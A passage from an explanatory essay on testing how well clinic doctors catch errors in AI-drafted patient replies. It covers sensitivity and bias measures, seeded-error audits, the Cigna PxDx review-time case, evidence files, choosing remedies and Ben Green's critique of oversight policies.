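| Doctor B | 80 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The usual formulas, which assume that the evidence in both kinds of draft follows a normal curve of the same width, are:

*d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]*

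Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. A sensitivity of zero means the doctor can't tell wrong drafts from right ones. The doctor is reluctant to object if *c* is positive and objects readily if it is negative.

Doctor A has the better detection rate but is much worse at telling correct drafts from flawed ones. In live use, where most drafts are correct, doctor A would mostly rewrite correct drafts and would probably introduce errors into some of them, as g-AMIE's overseers did with some diagnoses.

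The distinction also matters for choosing a remedy. Suppose the clinic warns doctor B about automation bias, and doctor B becomes neutral (*c* = 0) without getting any better at spotting errors. The detection rate rises from 80% to 89%, but the false alarm rate also rises, from 5% to 11%, so the detection rate alone would overstate the warning's benefit. If 50 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong, doctor B now catches four or five more errors and wrongly changes about 54 more correct drafts. That may be a good trade if a false alarm only leads to a quick call to the pharmacist, but a bad one if a patient stops taking a drug they need.

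Raising sensitivity takes more than a warning. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three things a person needs to notice a problem: access to the relevant information, the ability to pick it out, and a correct understanding of what it means. If doctors miss allergies because the allergy list is three clicks away, the clinic should move the list. If they see the allergy but don't know that the drug belongs to the same family, they need training or a pharmacist's help. By contrast, a target that rewards doctors for accepting drafts quickly probably affects their response bias, and the clinic can simply abolish the target.

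Response bias may also explain why reviewers get worse as software gets better. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), people miss rare threats because they become less inclined to report one. The doctors could still be as able to see an error, but after a thousand good drafts they would want more evidence before objecting.

Counting false alarms takes some planning. Buser and colleagues couldn't do it because the airport recorded only how many bags officers had rejected, and many of those contained only minor violations, such as a large bottle of shampoo or a laptop in the wrong place. The clinic's edit log has the same problem because it mixes false alarms with edits for style. Testers can avoid this by using drafts they know to be correct.

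### Comparison with unaided work

Even a good estimate of the detection rate doesn't show whether patients are better off with the tool. In the audit example, the doctors caught about half of the errors, and 1.7% of drafts went out with an error. If the same doctors would have made consequential errors in 2.5% of the replies they wrote themselves, the tool has made the clinic safer despite the mediocre review. If that rate would have been 1%, the tool has made the clinic more dangerous.

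To find out, the clinic can randomly divide incoming messages into two groups, one that doctors answer with the help of drafts and one that they answer without. Auditors then check both sets of replies for consequential errors, without knowing which replies began as drafts. If the auditors also check the drafts as the software wrote them, the clinic can test whether doctor and software together do better than either alone. Gaube and colleagues call this "synergy" and treat it as the most demanding standard of effective oversight.

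This test takes the most work because errors are rare in both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1.7% and 2.5%, the auditors would have to read about 5,000 replies in each group. Few clinics could do that alone, but a large hospital group or a supplier with many customers could.

A smaller test can show how drafts influence individual judgements. The EDPS suggests asking reviewers, where time allows, to record their own decision before they see the system's. For a few dozen messages, a doctor could note whether the patient needs urgent care and which drug, if any, should change before opening the draft. If the doctor notes the right answer but then sends a wrong one, that is a case of Goddard's negative consultation. Doing this for every message would use up much of the time the software is supposed to save.

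### Objections to testing reviewers

Some doctors will object that seeded errors are artificial, and airports have had this problem. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 officers rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% either contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers who learn to spot such flaws may search for them instead of for weapons. The officers found one of these faults in 65% of the images of loose items in trays but only 8% of the images of bags, so choosing better material can remove much of the problem. The clinic can mix seeded drafts with ordinary ones and ask a few colleagues to guess which are which. If they guess much better than chance, it should replace the seeded drafts they spotted.

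Deception is a more serious worry. The clinic would knowingly give its doctors false information, and doctors who discovered this by accident would be right to be angry. It should tell them beforehand that a small share of drafts will contain planted errors, agree the rules with them or their representatives, and reveal each error as soon as the doctor has dealt with the draft. The officers at Buser's airport knew that the system was monitoring them. As with AESIA's tests, doctors' awareness will probably raise the measured rate a little, but keeping their trust is worth that distortion. If awareness makes them permanently more careful, patients will benefit too.

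Testing is also a form of surveillance, and time stamps and error scores can easily become tools for disciplining people. Some airports reward or penalise officers according to their scores, and EU rules require extra training for those who fall below a minimum. The EDPS wants organisations to ask why the system made so much depend on one person before they ask why that person failed. Scoring individuals fairly would also take too many tests, so the clinic should report results for groups and use them to change workloads, screens and software. But somebody has to speak to a doctor who repeatedly sends long replies after four seconds, because patients are at risk. Before timing anyone, the clinic should also check the applicable employment and data protection rules.

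The audit of 600 drafts takes 50 hours if an auditor needs five minutes per draft, and visit notes with recordings take longer. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that such testing also requires people who can design studies, that results from one setting may not hold in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests. They suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by testing only where a checklist gives no clear result.

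For draft review, that would rely too much on the checklist, since a clinic could pass it while its doctors missed half of the errors. A small audit should be routine, with a larger one when the supplier changes the model or many new doctors arrive. The clinic can seed only the kinds of error that the audit suggests doctors are missing, and the supplier could build the library once for all its customers.

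Finally, people disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which a provider treats a hiring result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get an interview, the ratio is 75%. Under the provider's rule, a reviewer who accepts this result has missed an error, but the employer may reasonably think the process was fair. Medical errors are often clearer, since a patient either has a penicillin allergy or doesn't. But two good doctors may disagree about whether a three-week cough needs an appointment this week or next.

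The clinic can make its error counts more reliable by defining an error before the audit, with examples, and by having two auditors judge each suspected error separately, with a third deciding where they differ. It should also report how much the disputed cases change the estimate. If the auditors agreed on only four of the six errors in the unedited drafts, and the other counts stayed the same, the estimated detection rate would be 62% instead of 54%. That difference is far smaller than the sampling uncertainty, so the clinic would do better to spend its money on reading more drafts than on settling the two disputed errors.

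## Using the results as evidence and acting on them

In the example audit, the clinic's estimated detection rate was 54%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 68%. To decide whether to keep using the drafts, the clinic's board needs to know how many dangerous replies reach patients and whether doctors working alone would send fewer. It needs to know why the doctors missed the errors only when it chooses a remedy.

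A regulator would be more interested in the clinic's arrangements. The AI Act sets no pass mark for reviewers, so a rate of 54% wouldn't be a breach in itself. But it would give an inspector good reason to ask how many drafts each doctor reviews, how long they take, and what the clinic did when it learned the result.

A court usually considers one reply to one patient, and the clinic's overall detection rate can't show whether the doctor read that draft. But if the clinic knew from the audit that its doctors missed nearly half of the errors and changed nothing, it would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

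### Why automation bias is hard to prove

Suppose a doctor at the clinic sends a drafted reply telling a patient to keep taking a drug they are allergic to. The doctor may have trusted the draft, misread the record, or not known that the drug belonged to the same family as the one on the allergy list. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a single decision will rarely show which of these happened, because establishing a psychological bias usually takes many decisions.

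A single wrong decision made with erroneous computer output is weak evidence that the output caused the mistake. In the clinical studies that Goddard pooled, erroneous output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. If wrong output never prevented a mistake, only about a fifth of the wrong decisions made with it (0.26 ÷ 1.26) were due to the output, and clinicians would have made the rest anyway. In many civil cases, a claimant has to show that the alleged cause more likely than not made the difference, and a fifth is well short of that. The share would be higher wherever the effect is stronger.

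Experts could in principle recreate the clinic's review process in an experiment to test whether its doctors over-rely on drafts. Laux and Ruschemeier think this would probably cost too much and take too long after the event. Standardised tests for automation bias might one day be cheaper, but they cite the Implicit Association Test as a caution. That test is meant to reveal unconscious prejudice, and psychologists still dispute how well it predicts behaviour.

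Proving bias also requires knowing what the right decision was, which people may dispute. Court judgments are the extreme case, according to Laux and Ruschemeier, because only another legal procedure can establish that one is wrong.

They conclude that expert testimony on the conditions of review is the practical option for now. A psychologist could examine the technical documentation, the time stamps on decisions and what the provider told users about over-reliance. The EU Court of Justice does little fact-finding, and where the science was uncertain it has considered experts' credentials and whether they worked for public or private institutions. A court may therefore find an audit by the supplier's own consultant less persuasive than one by a university.

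This is sound advice for someone investigating after the harm has happened. But bad conditions show only that review was likely to fail, unless they made review impossible. A clinic that has been seeding errors for a year is in a much better position than Laux and Ruschemeier's expert, because it has repeated observations rather than a single case.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known case of critics using a company's own records to attack its human review involves the American health insurer Cigna. Cigna's PxDx software (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compares the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis code. If the two match under Cigna's coverage rules, Cigna pays. Otherwise, the claim goes to one of its medical directors, who are doctors, to sign the denial.

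In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal documents, including a monthly scorecard of how many cases each doctor had cleared. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and put the pace at 50 claims in ten seconds.

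Cigna disputes the average, but the caseload also points to very short reviews. According to the scorecard, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. A doctor who worked eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays in those months and did nothing else would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

Cigna (2023) responded in a press release that the media had misrepresented a process for speeding up payments to doctors. In a longer statement, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna says it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after the patient has had them. It says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code and patients can appeal. Cigna also denies that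 the process involves algorithms or artificial intelligence.

Some of this is a fair answer to the charge that PxDx stops people from getting care, but none of it shows how carefully the medical directors reviewed the claims that Cigna didn't pay automatically. It also doesn't matter here whether the software counts as an algorithm, since a doctor can rubber-stamp a lookup table's output as easily as a language model's.

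The time records can't show that the denials were wrong. The former executive who built the system said it gave Cigna a cheap way to identify claims it had a right to deny, and that may be true of most of them. It wasn't true of the $350 vitamin D test that Cigna refused to cover for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Appeals can't give an error rate, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, and those who do may well have stronger cases than those who don't. To measure the error rate, someone would have to check a random sample of the denials against the patients' files.

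### What the court has decided so far

Cigna's customers sued in California in July 2023. Their remaining claims concern who made the decisions, so they may not need to show an error rate. The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and California law allows only licensed health professionals to deny care on that ground. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they used the system and signed the results.

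The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that the plans' wording couldn't mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On the California claim, the judge added that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so these rulings aren't findings about what happened at Cigna. But they suggest that alleged review times can be enough for a case to survive a motion to dismiss.

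Cigna's records also helped its defense. One of its medical officers swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that the company had sent none to three of the six plaintiffs. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but had no evidence, so those three lost their claims about the review process. Plaintiffs in other cases have the same difficulty, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. Insurers sometimes deny that an algorithm handled the claim, and they usually hold the records that could settle the matter.

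The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because, as Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* explains, the plaintiffs hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. A claim doesn't become payable solely because its review was nominal.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. Access logs and testimony could confirm or refute this claim about what the doctors looked at.

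No court had ruled on whether the allegations were true by late August 2026. One plaintiff withdrew that month under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and Georgetown Law's *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corporation et al*, which tracks the filings, lists an "order of dismissal" for the following day. The case continues with two named plaintiffs. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to apply to represent everyone in the same position. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027. Customers are bringing a similar case in Connecticut.

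### An evidence file for the clinic

The clinic will be better placed than either side in the Cigna case if it collects its evidence before anyone asks for it. The supplier holds much of that evidence.

| Item | What it should contain | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | What the supplier sells the tool for, and which functions the clinic has switched on | Supplier and clinic |
| Known error types | The supplier's test results, errors reported by other customers, and the clinic's own findings | Mostly the supplier |
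| Software versions | The date and nature of each update | Supplier |
| Training and workload | Who has had what training, drafts per doctor per day, and time set aside for review | Clinic |
| Edits | Edit rate by type of edit, separately for notes and replies, with discarded drafts | Original drafts often with the supplier, final versions with the clinic |
| Audits and seeded errors | Number of drafts read, errors found, disputed cases, and the detection rate with its interval | Clinic |
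| Limits set in advance | The results that would make the clinic change or stop the tool, with the date it chose them | Clinic |
| Actions taken | What the clinic did after each result, and what the next measurement showed | Clinic, with the supplier's fixes |

The clinic should record when it set the limits, because it is tempting to choose them after seeing the results. Suppose it decides beforehand that no more than 1% of drafts should go out with a consequential error, and the audit then estimates 1.7%, with a range of roughly 0.9% to 3.3%. A manager could cite 0.9% to keep the tool or 3.3% to scrap it, so the clinic should also decide in advance which figure to compare with the limit. It could act on the estimate, and stop the riskiest drafts at once if even the bottom of the range is above the limit.

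Contracts can stop the clinic from obtaining or sharing several of these items. A supplier may delete the original drafts, treat its test results as trade secrets, or forbid customers to share what they find. Ideally before signing, the clinic should ask for the drafts in a form it can export, notice of updates, and permission to show everything to regulators, courts, auditors and affected patients. It should also make sure it can still get the drafts after the contract ends.

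Privacy law more often limits audits than prevents them. Under the GDPR, the clinic shouldn't keep recordings of visits longer than it needs them, but auditing for safety is a legitimate need that it can include in its retention schedule. A supplier that handles data on the clinic's behalf can't freely show the clinic drafts about another clinic's patients, but it can describe the errors in those drafts without identifying anyone. In the United States, federal privacy rules generally let a hospital use its own patients' records for quality assessment without asking each patient. Review times and error scores are also data about the doctors, so staff representatives may have a right to be informed or consulted.

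Some managers will reasonably worry that the file could be used against them. American law protects some patient-safety reviews from disclosure in court, and the clinic should take legal advice on this before the first audit. But having no file is also a risk, because if a patient were harmed, the clinic would have only the doctor's signature to show that anyone had reviewed the reply.

### Choosing a remedy

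In the example, 370 of 10,000 drafts contained a consequential error, and the doctors sent 170 of them. To meet the 1% limit, the clinic has to stop at least 70 more. If the software doesn't improve, the doctors will have to catch 73% of the drafts with such errors, up from 54%.

Awareness training was not enough to protect people from bad advice, either as the 20-hour course in Pakistan or as the warning in Skitka's experiment. Training is more promising when it teaches something specific, such as which drugs belong to the penicillin family.

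Laux and Ruschemeier list other measures suggested for reducing racial and gender bias in American courts, including on-screen prompts, a slower pace, simpler tasks and a record of past decisions. They caution that these measures may not carry over, because automation bias is mainly a problem of attention, not prejudice. They also mention testing people for bias before choosing them for a role, but a clinic with ten doctors can hardly do that when a fair score takes about 200 tests per person.

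The evidence for lowering workload is stronger, since Goddard found that time pressure and heavy workloads make people rely more on automation. This doesn't show how much detection would improve for each minute the clinic adds. Managers can also add time pressure. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), Debby Day, a former medical director at Cigna, said she kept finding errors in files that nurses had prepared, including one that listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn. She said her bosses didn't want to hear about the mistakes and told her to work faster. Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on decisions. Day's story is one person's account of a dispute with her employer, but a clinic that times its doctors should take it as a warning about how managers may use the data.

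The clinic could also make doctors record a judgement before the draft appears, such as whether the patient needs urgent care. This gives them something to compare with the draft, but they may still switch from a right answer to a wrong one, as happened in Goddard's negative consultations. The software can at least detect such a switch and ask the doctor to confirm it. Because this step takes time, the clinic should use it only for messages that mention symptoms or drugs.

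The studies of confidence levels that Goddard reviewed give some support for flagging uncertain passages. But the flags have to be accurate, and a language model can assign high confidence to an error. Doctors may also read the unflagged text less carefully, and flags in the text can't mark a symptom that the draft left out.

A second reviewer would have to catch 70 of the 170 errors that the first one missed, or 41%. That is possible, since physicians in the study of dictated notes removed 49% of the clinically significant errors that transcriptionists had left. But the physicians knew things the transcriptionists didn't, because they had seen the patients. When Van Terheyden first appealed, a second doctor reached the same wrong answer as the first. A pharmacist who checks the drugs is likely to add more than another tired doctor who reads the same text. Spending one minute on each of the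 10,000 drafts would take 167 hours. The clinic could instead use those hours to give its own doctors an extra minute per draft, and only a trial could show which works better.

Automated checks suit errors that a rule can detect. Software can compare every drug in a draft with the patient's allergy list, and its accuracy doesn't drop during the day. It can't check against an allergy that nobody recorded, and it will raise some false alarms. Checks by a second language model cover more kinds of error but may miss omissions, as Litvak's test showed.

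The remaining option is to stop drafting replies in the riskiest cases. Unlike the other remedies, this doesn't rely on a doctor noticing what the draft got wrong. Suppose a fifth of the drafts concern medication, and these account for 102 of the 170 missed errors. If doctors wrote those 2,000 replies themselves and made a consequential error in 1% of them, they would send 20 errors instead of 102, and the total would fall to 88, which is within the limit. The change would improve safety as long as doctors working alone made consequential errors in fewer than about 5% of these replies. No trial has tested this remedy at a clinic like this one. It also depends on sorting messages correctly, and a patient may mention a drug only in the last line.

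The clinic should therefore first stop using automated drafts for replies about medication and urgent symptoms, and add the allergy check as soon as the supplier can provide it. It can then try changes to workload and screens for the remaining drafts. Training is worth doing, but it shouldn't be the clinic's main response to poor audit results.

Checking whether a change has worked takes a much smaller sample with seeded errors than with an audit of ordinary drafts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.7% to 1% in the share of drafts sent with an error, auditors would need to read about 4,300 drafts before the change and as many after it. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 73% in the share of seeded errors that doctors catch, the clinic would need about 100 seeded errors in each period. It can put these errors into fictional messages in a few dedicated sessions,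 although doctors will know that they are being tested.

### Should the law rely on reviewers at all?

Ben Green would object that this repairs an arrangement nobody should have trusted. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that little evidence supports such policies. Most research, in his reading, suggests that people can't reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility.

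Green also argues that when policymakers assume people can oversee algorithms, their oversight policies in effect legitimise flawed tools. Officials feel safe adopting such a tool because a person will review its output, and if it then does harm, its vendor and the officials who chose it are less accountable. If the allegations against Cigna are true, its case fits this description closely, because the doctors' signatures let the company issue denials in bulk under laws that required a doctor to decide.

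Green proposes that government agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review this justification before the agency went ahead.

Review can be unreliable and still useful, as the dictation study suggests, but that doesn't answer Green's point about false security. At the clinic, a tool with errors in 3.7% of its drafts leads to errors in 1.7% of replies after review. A tool with errors in 1.5% of its drafts would be safer even without review. If a buyer accepts the worse tool because someone will review its drafts, review has made patients less safe.

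Defenders of human oversight can also argue that accuracy isn't its only purpose, since lawmakers may want people to make the decisions. That preference can't be refuted with detection rates, but it justifies much less when a reviewer simply approves a batch of 50 with one click.

A more practical reply is that justifying a tool in advance can go wrong too. Officials can be as optimistic about a purchase as reviewers are about a draft, tests before launch only simulate real use, and the supplier may change the model a month later. These are good reasons to keep measuring after launch, but not to skip the justification.

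Green writes about governments, whose decisions people often can't avoid. A public vote on a clinic's drafting software would be excessive, but his demand for evidence still applies. Before switching on the drafts, the clinic could have tested its doctors on fictional messages, with 100 seeded errors among many correct drafts, and learned within a few weeks roughly how many errors they would miss. It would then have known which drafts to leave switched off before any reached a patient.
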